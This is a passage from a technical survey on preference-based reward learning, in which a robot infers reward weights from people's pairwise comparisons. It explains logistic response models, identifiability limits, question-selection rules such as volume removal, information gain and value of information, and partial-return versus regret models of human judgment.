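P(A preferred to B | w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·ψ))

The number β describes how consistent the person is. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and as β grows, the probability of picking the scenario with the higher reward approaches 1. Biyik and colleagues use the formula without a separate β, which is equivalent to setting β = 1. The model assumes that only the reward gap affects the answer, not, for example, which scenario appears first.

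The three gaps in the table are small. With β = 1, the user answers the first question, which has a gap of 0.5, truthfully with a probability of only 0.62. For the gaps of 1 and 1.5, the probabilities are 0.73 and 0.82. Multiplying the three gives a 0.37 probability that all the answers are truthful. In the other 63% of cases, at least one answer would be wrong and the hard inequalities would exclude the true weights. For a more consistent user with β = 4, this would happen in only 14% of cases.

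One way to estimate the weights is to choose those that make the actual answers most probable, which is called maximum likelihood. In this example the three gaps are p − c − 2, 6 − p and c − 1, which always add up to 3. The product of the three probabilities is largest when the gaps are equal, which happens at c = 2 and p = 5. The estimate is again the centre of the triangle, whatever the value of β. With β = 1, the answers have a probability of 0.39 under these weights and 0.37 under the true ones, so three answers give little evidence for one set over the other.

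Bayesian updating keeps track of all the possible weights instead of choosing one set. The program starts with a prior distribution p(w), which says how plausible each set of weights is before any answers. After an answer, it computes the posterior distribution,

p(w | answer) ∝ P(answer | w) p(w)

and uses this as the prior for the next answer. The symbol ∝ means that the program rescales the results so that the probabilities sum to one.

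The weights c = 4 and p = 5 lie outside the triangle because they violate p > c + 2 by 1. With β = 1, the three answers have a probability of 0.19 under these weights, so under a uniform prior they remain half as plausible as the true weights. The weights c = 5 and p = 3 violate the same constraint by 4 and are about 22 times less plausible than the true ones. Over the whole range of c and p, the three answers raise the probability that the weights lie in the triangle from 6% to about 22%. Treating the answers as hard constraints would raise it to 100%.

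The posterior has no simple formula, so Biyik and colleagues sample weights from it with an adaptive Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that visits each region in proportion to its probability. To speed this up, they replace the logistic curve with min(1, exp(w·ψ)), where ψ again points from the rejected scenario to the preferred one. Weights that agree with an answer then get a value of 1, and for weights that disagree, the value falls exponentially as the violation grows. If the prior is uniform, the posterior is flat inside the polytope and decreases outside it.

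A fitted model can also reduce the number of questions. Weng and colleagues fit the logistic model to the tutor's answers by maximum likelihood, then refit it to random resamples of those answers to see how much the estimates vary. To compare two options, the robot uses the model if the predicted probabilities are all above or all below one half, and asks the tutor otherwise. In simulations on random MDPs with 100 to 500 states, the tutor had to settle at most a fifth of the comparisons, and the average loss was below 1% relative to a program that always asked. They give no error rate for the simulated tutor, so these figures are better evidence that the method saves questions than that it works when the tutor makes mistakes.

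Market researchers have worked on the same estimation problem since the 1970s, under the name conjoint analysis. They ask people to rank or choose between descriptions of products that differ in several attributes, then use linear programming or logistic models to estimate how much each attribute adds to a product's appeal. Price often serves as the unit of comparison, as minutes of lateness do for the delivery robot. Dividing an attribute's weight by the weight of one dollar gives its worth in dollars, just as p = 5 means that an interruption is as bad as five minutes of lateness.

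### What comparisons cannot identify

Some properties of the reward, such as its offset, remain unknown however many comparisons the user makes. *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback* (Drago, Mussi and Metelli, 2026) studies tasks with a fixed number of steps and a separate reward function for each step. Every trajectory in these tasks collects exactly one reward per step, so adding a different constant to each step's reward function would not change any answer.

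The weight of a feature that never differs within a pair is also unidentifiable, because its entry in ψ is always zero. If both deliveries in every question carry the same kind of parcel, the answers contain no information about how much the kind of parcel matters. Under Bayesian updating, the posterior for that weight equals the prior, unless the prior linked it to other weights. A sensible design can cause this. Biyik and colleagues give both trajectories in a question the same starting state to make them comparable, so any feature that depends only on the starting state cancels. This matters only if the robot can choose when or where to start, as well as what to do from there.

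Features that always vary together cause a different problem. Suppose every crowded corridor in the questions has a tiled floor, which makes the robot's wheels rattle, and every uncrowded corridor has carpet. The answers can show that crowds and tiles together have a penalty of 2.5, but not how much of it comes from each. The user may mind only the crowds, or only the noise. Both explanations fit the answers equally well, but they lead to different routes in a building with crowded carpeted corridors and uncrowded tiled ones. In general, the answers can't distinguish between two sets of weights that give the same w·ψ for every question. A designer can check for this before asking anyone, since it depends only on the questions.

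Under a logistic model, the answers can't determine the size of the weights w separately from the person's consistency β, because the formula contains only their product. Penalties of 5, 2.5 and 1 with β = 1 give the same probabilities as penalties of 10, 5 and 2 with β = 0.5. A person who cares more but answers carelessly therefore looks the same as one who cares less but answers carefully. This ambiguity doesn't affect the ratios between the weights, so it doesn't change the robot's best policy.

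Researchers deal with this by fixing either β or the scale of the rewards. Weng and colleagues hold β constant while they fit the rewards, then rescale the result so that the highest reward is 1. Drago and colleagues list the offset, but not the scale, as unidentifiable under the Bradley–Terry model, because they take the logistic curve, and with it β, as known. Biyik and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to 1, which, together with β = 1, also limits how consistent the user's answers can be in the model. The delivery robot's weights (−5, −2.5, −1) have a length of 5.7. If the features stayed in their present units and the weights shrank to length 1, the gap of 0.5 would become 0.09, and the probability of a truthful answer would fall from 0.62 to 0.52. The program would then learn very little from each answer, so the designer has to take the length limit into account when choosing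 the features' units.

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, put a prior on the consistency as well as the reward and estimate the two jointly. They learn from a person's observed behaviour instead of comparisons, but their model also multiplies consistency by value. The data still determine only the product, so the priors determine how it is split between the two.

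### Recovering the reward everywhere

Regan and Boutilier's simulated program found the best policy while most of the reward was still uncertain. That policy is enough for a robot that stays in one building. If the robot moves to a building where crowds are common and shortcuts are rare, it may need rewards it didn't have to learn in the first building. Drago and colleagues therefore aim for a reward function that is accurate for every state and action and explains the person's preference between any two trajectories. They acknowledge that this tends to take more questions than finding a good policy.

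Without assumed features, each state-action pair has its own unknown reward at each step. If the person never makes mistakes, the program has to find the correct order of all n state-action pairs at every step. A program that chooses all its questions in advance may need n(n − 1)/2 questions per step, one for each possible comparison. A program that uses earlier answers to choose later questions can sort the state-action pairs, which takes on the order of n log₂ n questions. With 50 state-action pairs, as in Regan and Boutilier's random MDPs, there are 1,225 possible questions per step, and sorting takes at least 215 in the worst case.

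Drago and colleagues prove that leaving out even one necessary question can, in the worst case, make the error in the recovered reward as large as the whole range of rewards. If no answer shows which of two neighbouring items is better, the first could have almost the lowest possible reward and the second almost the highest, or the reverse.

Oddly, a person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. Under the logistic model with a known β, the frequency of an answer shows the size of the gap:

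gap in reward = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P))

With β = 1, if a user picks the on-time interruption over a six-minute delay 73% of the time, the gap between the two options is 1, so p = 5. If the same user picks a one-minute delay over the crowd 82% of the time, the gap is 1.5, so c = 2.5. A perfectly consistent user would give the same answer every time, which shows only the sign of the gap. With exact frequencies, Drago and colleagues need n − 1 questions per step.

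In practice the program has to estimate each frequency by repeating the question. After 100 repetitions, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 0.23 if the true gap is 1, but 0.75 if the true gap is 4, because the user then picks the worse scenario less than 2% of the time. Drago and colleagues prove more generally that the fewest answers are needed when the preferences are close to even. They find this counterintuitive, since larger gaps would seem more informative, and suggest that it may be a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model for this purpose. The result also requires the repeated answers to be independent. A person who remembers the question will probably repeat their earlier answer, which makes the frequency a poor measure of the gap.

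Their algorithm first looks for a chain of questions in which each state-action pair is compared with one of similar reward, then repeats those questions to estimate the gaps. They tested it with simulated answers on random five-step MDPs that had three to seven states and the same number of actions. In the smallest MDPs, with rewards between 0 and 1, its policies were nearly optimal. Their average value was 3.572 even with the loosest error tolerance, against an optimum of 3.576. But finding the chain took an average of 342 rounds of at least eight questions each, even at the least demanding setting. An MDP with only nine state-action pairs therefore required an average of more than 2,700 answers before the final estimation began.

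No user would answer that many questions about a delivery robot. An additive reward makes most of them unnecessary, because once the robot knows p and c, it can calculate the reward of every delivery in any building, including deliveries unlike those in the questions. Those rewards may be wrong if the user's preferences aren't additive for the new deliveries or if the list of features is incomplete.

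## Which pair of scenarios should the robot ask about next?

A planning program can generate thousands of pairs of scenarios, but a user will answer only a few questions. The program therefore needs a selection rule that scores each pair, so that it can ask about the pair with the highest score. Finding the best series of questions is computationally intractable in general, so most programs choose one question at a time.

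To compare the rules, suppose the delivery robot has narrowed the penalty p for an interruption to two equally plausible values, 2 and 8. Each question pairs an on-time delivery that interrupts someone with an alternative, and the user answers according to the logistic model with β = 1.

### Random pairs and volume removal

The simplest rule is to pick one of the N candidate pairs uniformly at random. This takes no computation, and researchers use it as a baseline. However, the robot can already predict the answers to many of the questions chosen this way. For example, if the alternative is a delivery one minute late, a user with p = 8 will almost always choose the late delivery, and a user with p = 2 will choose it 73% of the time.

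Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues proposed a rule called volume removal in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017). In a Bayesian update, before the program rescales the result, the total plausibility of all the weights falls from 1 to P(answer), the average probability that the robot had given to that answer. The removed volume is the difference, 1 − P(answer). For a question with scenarios A and B, the expected removal is

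P(A)(1 − P(A)) + P(B)(1 − P(B)) = 1 − P(A)² − P(B)²

The expected removed volume is largest when the robot gives each answer a probability of one half. If the user never makes mistakes, maximizing it is sensible because the removed volume is the share of possible weights that the answer rules out. The best question then cuts the polytope in half, just as a bound query at the midpoint halves an interval.

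If the user makes mistakes, the rule can fail badly. The table shows the rule's scores for three alternatives to the on-time interruption, along with the information gain, which I define below.

| Alternative | P(interruption) if p = 2 | P(interruption) if p = 8 | Average | Volume removal | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same delivery | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| five minutes late | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
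| one minute late | 0.27 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.15 |

Volume removal gives the top score to a question with two identical deliveries. Either answer has probability one half under both possible values of p, so the update halves the plausibility of each value, which counts as a removed volume of 0.50. Rescaling then restores both plausibilities to their previous values, so the robot learns nothing. The one-minute question scores only 0.23, even though it would have taught the robot something.

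Bıyık, Palan and colleagues prove in *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) that this holds generally. With K options, the score can never exceed 1 − 1/K, and K identical options always reach that limit. Nearly identical options come very close to it. In their example, a robot has to learn how fast to reach for a plate, and any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally plausible. Volume removal makes it ask whether the user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. A perfect observer's answer would halve the range, but a real person can't see the difference.

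Volume removal had nevertheless worked well in earlier experiments. Bıyık and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of the optimisation, since the search usually gets stuck at some other pair before it finds the highest-scoring one, which is useless. If so, the earlier results give little reason to trust the rule, because they depended on the search failing to maximise it.

### Subtracting the person's own uncertainty

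The trouble with volume removal is that it uses only the average prediction. An average of one half can mean that the two possible users would give opposite answers, as in the five-minute question, or that both would toss a coin. Bıyık and colleagues separate these cases with information gain, a standard quantity from information theory:

information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w)

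Here H is entropy, −Σ P log₂ P, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit and a certain outcome has none. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the user will answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot knew the user's weights. This remaining uncertainty comes from the user's hesitation between the scenarios.

For the identical deliveries, both terms are one bit, so the gain is zero. For the five-minute question, the robot's uncertainty is again one bit, but a user with either value of p would give the same answer 95% of the time, an entropy of 0.28 bits, so the gain is 0.72 bits. The rule therefore favours questions whose answers the robot can't predict but the user can give confidently, without a separate term for how easy they are to answer.

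The same number also measures how much the robot learns about the weights. Before the five-minute question, the robot's uncertainty about p is one bit. If the user picks the interruption, the probability of p = 2 rises to 95% and the uncertainty falls to 0.28 bits, again a drop of 0.72. The two calculations always agree, but the one based on answers is easier because the program needs only the predicted answers under a sample of possible weights. That calculation takes about as much computation as volume removal.

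Choosing questions greedily, one at a time, also has a guarantee under this rule. A question tends to add less information when the robot has already asked others. Bıyık and colleagues use this property to show that a greedy program can get at least a fraction 1 − ε of the information from the best possible series by asking ln(1/ε) times as many questions. For 95% of the information, it asks about three times as many. The result assumes a finite set of questions and ignores sampling errors.

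Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that how well information gain selects questions depends on the accuracy of its response model. Under the logistic model, any question with a large reward gap is easy to answer, even if the two deliveries differ in many features.

### Results with simulated users and with people

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, an autonomous car, a robot that tosses an object into baskets, and a Fetch robot arm that reaches among obstacles. They drew 100 random sets of weights and generated answers with the logistic model. For each question, the program chose from 500,000 random pairs. They measured success by the alignment between the learned and true weights, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction.

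Information gain learned faster on all four tasks. Its questions also led to fewer mistakes, where a mistake means that the simulated user picked the scenario with the lower reward:

| Task | Mistakes with information gain | Mistakes with volume removal |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract control | 2.8 | 6.0 |
| Car | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Tossing | 3.3 | 5.6 |
| Reaching | 3.5 | 5.1 |

The difference was greatest in early questions. Random questions led to only slightly more mistakes than information gain, presumably because a random pair often contains an obviously better option, which makes the question easy to answer but may not make it informative. Information gain also kept its lead when users could answer "About Equal", even though this option stops identical scenarios from being the best choice for volume removal.

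These results show that information gain works when the response model is correct, because that model generated the answers. The user study is a better test of whether the questions are easy for people. Fifteen people answered questions about the car and the tossing robot, and 12 answered questions about a real Fetch robot. For each task, participants first ranked the features, to encourage consistent answers. They then answered 15 questions from each rule in random order, without knowing which rule had produced each question.

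After each question, participants rated on a seven-point scale how easy it was to choose. They found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported more pairs they couldn't tell apart with volume removal, and the difference was significant for the car and the tossing robot.

At the end of those two tasks, participants saw one trajectory optimised for the weights learned with each rule, and significantly preferred the information gain trajectory (p < 0.05). This result matters most because an easy question is of little use if the robot learns the wrong weights from it. But it comes from 15 people and one pair of trajectories per task, and people who have just ranked the features may answer more consistently than ordinary users.

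### When to stop asking

Questions take up the user's time, so the robot should stop asking at some point. Bıyık and colleagues assign each question a cost in the same units as its information gain. The robot finds the question with the largest gain minus cost, and stops if that difference is negative. They prove that this rule is optimal when the goal is to maximise total information minus total cost. Because of diminishing returns, if no single question's gain exceeds its cost now, no series of further questions can be expected to gain more than its total cost.

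Suppose the robot only asks questions worth more than 0.1 bits. The five-minute question is worth 0.72 bits, so the robot asks it. If the user picks the interruption, a second question of the same kind is worth 0.16 bits, assuming the user's errors are independent, so the robot asks again. If the user picks the interruption again, the probability that p = 2 rises to 99.8%. Less than 0.03 bits of uncertainty remain, so no question can be worth 0.1 bits and the robot stops.

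The cost can also vary between questions. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues gave a lower cost to pairs that differed much more in one feature than in any other, because they expected people to find these easier to interpret. They set the basic cost using 100 simulated users and tested it on 100 others. On all four tasks, the program stopped asking questions when its total information minus cost was close to the maximum.

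The designer still has to decide how many seconds of a user's time a bit is worth, and there is no obvious answer. Bits also measure what the robot learns about the weights even when that knowledge doesn't affect what the robot does.

### Asking only when the answer could change the action

The expected value of information addresses this by scoring a question in units of reward. Like the regret-based rule of Regan and Boutilier, it ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision, but it averages over the possible weights instead of guarding against the worst case. For actions a in the current state s, it is

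Σ P(answer) · maxₐ E[Q(s,a) | answer] − maxₐ E[Q(s,a)]

where the sum runs over the possible answers. The first part is the expected value of the action that the robot will choose once it has the answer. The second is the expected value of the action it would choose without asking.

Suppose the robot must choose between the shortcut through the meeting room, which has a penalty of p, and the detour, which makes the delivery seven minutes late. If p is equally likely to be 2 or 8, the shortcut has an expected reward of −5, so the robot would take it. If the robot first asks the five-minute question and the user picks the interruption, the expected p falls to 2.28 and the robot still takes the shortcut. If the user picks the late delivery, the expected p rises to 7.72 and the robot switches to the detour. Asking therefore raises the expected reward to −4.64, a gain of 0.36 on this delivery,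 equivalent to about 20 seconds less lateness.

If the detour arrives nine minutes late instead, the shortcut is better for both values of p. The question still has an information gain of 0.72 bits, but its value is zero because the robot will take the shortcut whatever the user answers. A question's value also depends on how often the decision recurs. A question worth 0.36 on one delivery may not be worth interrupting the user for, but over a hundred such deliveries it saves 36 minutes' worth of penalty.

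*Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023) uses this idea to decide both what to ask and when. The robot asks questions during the task, and each question compares two actions it could take next instead of two whole trajectories. Before deployment, the robot learns the long-term value of each action under many possible rewards. During the task, it keeps a probability for each reward and computes the value of every possible question at each step. It asks the most valuable question if that value exceeds a threshold, and otherwise takes the action with the highest expected value.

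The formula in their paper has the maximum inside the expectation, so it averages the value of each possible user's best action, which would make every question worthless. In the example, the average would be −4.5 both before and after the question, because asking doesn't change which users are possible or how likely they are. But their verbal description, the expected improvement in the value of the action the robot takes, matches the formula above.

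The method simplifies the problem by assuming that this will be the last question of the task, so it can overestimate or underestimate the value of asking now, depending on what later questions could add. It also estimates an action's value as if the robot would know the user's reward from the next step on, which is too optimistic. Myers and colleagues suggest that these errors may partly cancel, because the optimism matters most where the robot will later have a good reason to ask.

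Twenty-two people tried the method in a simulated car on a crowded highway. They stated a preferred lane and speed, then answered questions over five drives with each of three methods, without knowing which was which. The two baselines both asked about the two actions with the highest expected value. One asked at random times, and the other asked whenever the value of its best action was very uncertain.

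| Measure | Value of information | Uncertainty | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions asked | 8.2 | 10.3 | 8.8 |
| Same question in consecutive steps | 0.0 | 8.5 | 1.0 |
| Deviation from preferred speed | 7.9% | 14.7% | 11.3% |
| "Asked at the important decision points" (1–7) | 5.3 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| "Drove in the way I wanted" (1–7) | 5.4 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

The repeated questions are the most striking result. A robot that asks because it is uncertain will keep asking if the answer doesn't remove the uncertainty, whereas one that uses the value of information has no reason to. Participants rated the method significantly better than random questions on every measure, but significantly better than the uncertainty baseline only on the timing of the questions. Simulated experts gave the answers in further tests on grid worlds and block pushing, including one with a real robot arm.

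The method asks questions during the task and assumes that the user answers immediately, but a driver who has to choose between braking and changing lanes may not have time. Single actions can also be hard to compare when they are small movements of a robot arm.

### Planning several questions ahead

A program that considers only the next question can miss a useful series. Suppose the detour arrives 7.8 minutes late. One answer to the five-minute question can raise the expected p to at most 7.72, so the robot takes the shortcut whatever the user says. The question therefore has a value of zero, and the program doesn't ask it. But two answers in favour of the late delivery would raise the expected p to 7.99, and the robot would switch to the detour. Asking twice is worth about 0.08 per delivery.

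Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Construction*, plan the whole series of questions. They work on decision aiding, where software helps a person rank alternatives, and they assume an additive value function. They treat the questioning as an MDP in which the state is the answers so far, the action is the next question, and the reward is the reduction in the variance of the posterior over the person's value function.

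There are far too many possible series of questions to examine, so the program uses Monte Carlo tree search, the technique behind the Go program AlphaGo. It builds a tree of possible questions. In each of 300 rounds, it follows a promising branch, adds a new question, completes the series with random questions and predicted answers, and records how much the variance falls. Later rounds concentrate on the branches that reduced the variance most, but still explore some others. The program then asks the first question on the best branch and repeats the search after it gets the answer.

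Wang and colleagues tested this with simulated decision-makers on small problems, with six to ten alternatives and two to five criteria. The tree search left a lower variance than random questions did in 588 of 640 runs, each with two to eight questions. It left a lower variance than each of five other selection rules in 465 to 477 of the runs. The advantage tended to grow with the number of questions.

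It isn't clear how much of this advantage comes from planning ahead. The tree search minimises the variance directly, while the other rules have different objectives. On two measures closer to those objectives, the uncertainty about pairs of alternatives and about ranks, the tree search won fewer runs, between 406 and 434 of the 640. Two of the other rules also had versions that looked two questions ahead, which did no better than the best rule that looked only one ahead. So far, the evidence for planning ahead comes from simulated answers to problems much smaller than a robot's.

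### What people infer from the questions

The rules so far account only for what the robot learns from the user's answers. The user also forms an impression of the robot from its questions, and an informative question can give the wrong impression. Habibian, Jonnavittula and Losey (2022) studied this problem in *Here's What I've Learned*.

Suppose the delivery robot has learned that the user hates interruptions but is still unsure about crowds. It shows the user two deliveries that each interrupt three people, one through a crowded corridor and one through an empty corridor. The interruptions cancel, so the robot learns as much about crowds from the answer as it would if neither delivery interrupted anyone. But to the user, the robot seems about to interrupt three people either way, so the user reasonably concludes that it has learned nothing from the earlier answers.

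Habibian and colleagues address this by modeling what a person would infer about the robot's knowledge from each question, and choosing questions that are informative and also reveal what the robot has learned. In the example, the robot would show two interruption-free deliveries that differ only in the corridor. With an additive reward, this loses no information, at least under the response model. They tested the approach in simulations, online surveys and in-person studies, and found that the robot learned about as fast as with purely informative questions while giving people a better idea of what it had learned.

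Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, instead have the robot explain in words what it is unsure about. Their robot starts with demonstrations, in which people tend to neglect some features. An earlier method identifies the neglected features from the demonstrations, and a language model estimates which features are irrelevant to the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about the neglected ones, and sets the weights of the irrelevant ones close to zero. It then selects pairs by information gain, which favors pairs that differ in the neglected features because those are the features it is still uncertain about.

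With each pair, the robot can show a sentence asking the user to focus on those features. The response model accounts for this with a separate consistency βₗ for each feature l in each question:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−Σ βₗ wₗ ψₗ))

where ψₗ is the difference between the scenarios in feature l. If the robot asks the user to focus on interruptions, the program sets β to zero for crowds and lateness, so those features have no effect on the predicted answer. Without an explanation, every feature has the same β, as in the ordinary logistic model.

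In simulations with a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup of coffee, the corrected starting beliefs raised the reward of the robot's chosen trajectories by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten, compared with standard information gain. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions in one configuration. The explanations had mixed effects. They helped at first when the demonstrations had neglected only one feature, but performance then declined as the robot asked more questions.

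This decline occurs because a weight measures how much a feature matters relative to the others. If the user looks only at interruptions, their answers don't directly compare interruptions with lateness, so the robot can't learn from them how many minutes of lateness an interruption is worth. Merker and colleagues suggest that the robot should broaden the user's attention again once it has learned enough about the neglected feature, but leave this to future work.

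They also ran a study in which 12 people answered questions about the coffee task under four conditions, with and without the corrected beliefs and with and without explanations. In each condition, each person answered ten questions for each of two neglected features. Correcting the beliefs and adding explanations each significantly improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for both), and each helped more when combined with the other. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer and reduced the reported workload, but participants did not significantly prefer them. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature over the others.

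The human participants answered according to preferences the experimenters gave them. The experimenters told them the task's four objectives and showed them good trajectories, then measured how well the robot recovered the reward behind those trajectories. The experimenters also gave the program the correct list of neglected features. The study therefore shows that people can follow such explanations, but it doesn't test what happens if the robot directs their attention to the wrong feature.

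### Constructing the scenarios

A selection rule can only choose among the pairs it is given, and random trajectories may produce few good pairs. *CRED*, by Tung, Kumar and colleagues, constructs pairs from the robot's current beliefs. It samples possible weights from those beliefs, keeps a varied subset, and plans the best trajectory for each, so every option is one that some plausible user would want. It then asks about the pair with the highest information gain. For the delivery robot, it would plan the best route for p = 2 and the best route for p = 8, and ask the user which is better.

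This fails when both users have the same best route. In a building where the detour arrives nine minutes late, for example, the shortcut is best for both, so the question would compare two identical routes. CRED therefore also varies the environment. In an imagined building where the detour arrives seven minutes late, the two routes differ and the question is worth 0.50 bits. If the detour arrives five minutes late, the question is worth 0.72 bits. CRED searches for such environments with Bayesian optimisation, which builds a statistical model of how informative each environment is likely to be and uses it to decide which to try next.

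Tung and colleagues tested this with simulated answers on three tasks: landing a spacecraft, moving a robot arm over a table, and navigating a delivery robot across different terrains. The program could vary the wind, object positions and terrain type. They also ran a user study on manipulation and navigation. They report that CRED learned more accurate rewards from fewer questions than earlier methods, and that participants found it less mentally demanding. An answer about an imagined building is useful in the real one only if the user's weights are the same in both.

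## Do people judge the action itself or what will follow from it?

When a robot asks "Which action is better here?", it doesn't say how far ahead the person should look. The person might compare only the immediate effects of the two actions, add up everything the robot shows, or think ahead to how each delivery will end. Regan and Boutilier warned in 2009 that a state can look good merely because it leads to other good states, but their method did not address this problem.

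### One question, two meanings

Suppose the delivery robot has reached a crowded corridor. If it waits a minute for the crowd to thin, it will miss the lift and lose four more minutes, so waiting has a penalty of 1 now and 4 later. Crossing the crowd has a penalty of c = 2.5 now and nothing later. Two users with the same weights can disagree here without either making a mistake. A user who compares only immediate rewards chooses waiting, at −1 against −2.5, while a user who also counts later consequences chooses crossing, at −2.5 against −5.

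What the robot learns depends on whether it reads the answer in the way the user meant it:

| The user judges | and chooses | Read as immediate reward | Read as long-term value |
|---|---|---|---|
| immediate reward | waiting | c > 1 | c > 5 |
| long-term value | crossing | c < 1 | c < 5 |

The true c is 2.5, so the robot is right only when its reading matches the user's. If it wrongly infers c < 1, it will go through two crowded corridors to save two minutes, which gives this user a penalty of 5 instead of 2.

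Asking again doesn't help, and can make things worse, because the user will give the same answer for the same reason. Under the logistic model with β = 1, a user who judges consequences picks crossing about 92% of the time, since the gap in long-term value is 2.5. If the robot takes this as a gap in immediate reward, it solves 1 − c = 2.5 and gets c = −1.5, which makes crowds a bonus. Every further answer then makes the robot more confident in that estimate.

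### Partial return and regret

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turn these readings into two response models. Both apply to segments, which are short stretches of a trajectory. The partial return R of a segment σ is the sum of the rewards inside it, and the partial-return model puts that sum into the logistic formula:

R(σ) = Σ r(sₜ, aₜ)

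P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

Most research on learning from comparisons assumes this model. For a segment with only one action, the partial return is the immediate reward.

The regret model is about how far the decisions in a segment fall short of the best ones. Write V*(s) and Q*(s,a) for the long-term values of a state and of an action if the robot acts optimally afterwards. Then

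regret(σ) = Σ [V*(sₜ) − Q*(sₜ, aₜ)]

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(regret(B) − regret(A))))

Each term is zero if the action is optimal and positive otherwise. At the crowded corridor, V* is −2.5, so the regret is 0 for crossing and −2.5 − (−5) = 2.5 for waiting. This loss is measured under the person's own reward, whereas minimax regret uses the worst reward still possible.

If nothing in the segment is left to chance, the sum simplifies to

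regret(σ) = V*(start) − [R(σ) + V*(end)]

so the two models differ only in the values of the states where the segment starts and ends. These can matter a great deal. Knox and colleagues give the example of a car that is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, and another that escapes a crash with a scrape. The first segment has the higher partial return because the scrape has a penalty and the crash lies outside the segment. Most people would presumably prefer the second, as the regret model predicts.

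When outcomes depend on chance, people may also disagree about whether luck should count. At the junction described earlier, the quiet corridor, whose far door may be locked, has an expected penalty of 3, against 2.5 for the crowded one. Taking the quiet corridor therefore has a regret of 0.5, even when the door turns out to be open. A user who judges by results would prefer that lucky trip to the crowded one. For such users, Knox and colleagues suggest keeping the simplified formula, which gives the lucky trip a regret of −2.5 and the unlucky one a regret of 7.5. The negative of this simplified regret is called the change in expected return.

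The regret model also has a theoretical guarantee that the partial-return model lacks. Knox and colleagues prove that if people follow the regret model and answer every possible question infinitely often, any reward function that best fits their answers has the same optimal policies as the true one. In one of their counterexamples for partial return, a robot can play safe for a reward of 0 or take an even gamble between winning some amount and losing 10. A perfectly consistent person who judges partial return ranks winning above playing safe and playing safe above losing, whether the prize is 9 or 11. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize exceeds 10, so the robot can't tell from these answers whether to take it.

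The drawback is that V* is harder to compute. It depends on the best policy, which changes with the weights, so an answer no longer gives a single linear inequality. Knox and colleagues prepare a set of policies in advance and compute how much of each feature the robot can expect to collect under each one. For any candidate weights, the value of each policy is then a weighted sum of these amounts, and the highest value approximates V*. This shortcut requires the reward to be a weighted sum of features.

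### Which model fits people's answers?

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a delivery task they designed, in which a van drives across a ten-by-ten grid. Each move costs $1, or $2 on brick. A coin adds $1, a roadblock subtracts $1, reaching the destination earns $50 and hitting a sheep loses $50. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk learned these amounts by driving the van through practice maps. Each then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

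Each model's score is its average log loss, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the answers people gave. Guessing 50–50 scores 0.69, partial return 0.62 and regret 0.57. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 50%, 54% and 57%, so regret fits better, but neither model predicts individual answers well. Pairs with the same difference in partial return give more direct evidence that people look ahead. Within these pairs, people still tended to choose the segment that did more to improve the van's prospects, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3.

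The regret model also needed fewer answers to learn a useful reward. Knox and colleagues split the data into small training sets and counted how often the learned reward led to a policy that achieved over 90% of the possible improvement over random driving. The regret model succeeded more often with sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, and both models always succeeded with about 180 or more. However, the researchers had collected a second batch of pairs solely to improve the partial-return model's performance, and without that batch that model did worse than a van driving at random.

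These participants could see the whole map and knew the value of everything on it, so thinking ahead was easier than it would be in an unfamiliar building. But the best route was deliberately hard to find from most positions, which makes the regret model's assumption that people recognise good decisions less likely to hold.

### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

If people judge by regret, it is surprising that programs built on partial return work as well as they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, offer an explanation. They define the optimal advantage of an action as

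A*(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − V*(s)

which is the negative of its regret. A program that assumes partial return looks for numbers whose sums explain the answers. If people judge by regret, the numbers it finds are advantages, and the program then plans with them as if they were rewards.

This mistake is harmless if the program learns the advantages exactly. In every state, the best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage. The robot's highest possible total is therefore 0, which it reaches only by taking a best action at every step. At the crowded corridor, the program would learn 0 for crossing and −2.5 for waiting, so the robot would correctly cross.

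Errors in the learned advantages, though, may put the best action in some states slightly above or below 0. Knox and colleagues find that the damage depends on loops, segments that start and end in the same state. If the learned advantages around a loop add up to more than 0, the robot can gain reward by repeating the loop instead of finishing the delivery. The researchers recommend a simpler method that avoids this, in which the robot skips planning and takes the action with the highest learned advantage in each state.

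Neither remedy helps much with learning an additive reward. The argument only holds if the reward function can represent the advantages, as a table with a separate number for every state and action can. A weighted sum of crowds, interruptions and minutes late generally can't, which is why the robot learned a bonus of 1.5 for crowds. Advantages also depend on the building. If the lift waited for the robot, this user's total reward would be −1 for waiting and −2.5 for crossing, so waiting would be better. A robot that had stored advantages of 0 for crossing and −2.5 for waiting would still cross. It would have to relearn the advantages in the new situation, but could keep using the true weights if it had learned those instead.

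### Can designers steer people towards a model?

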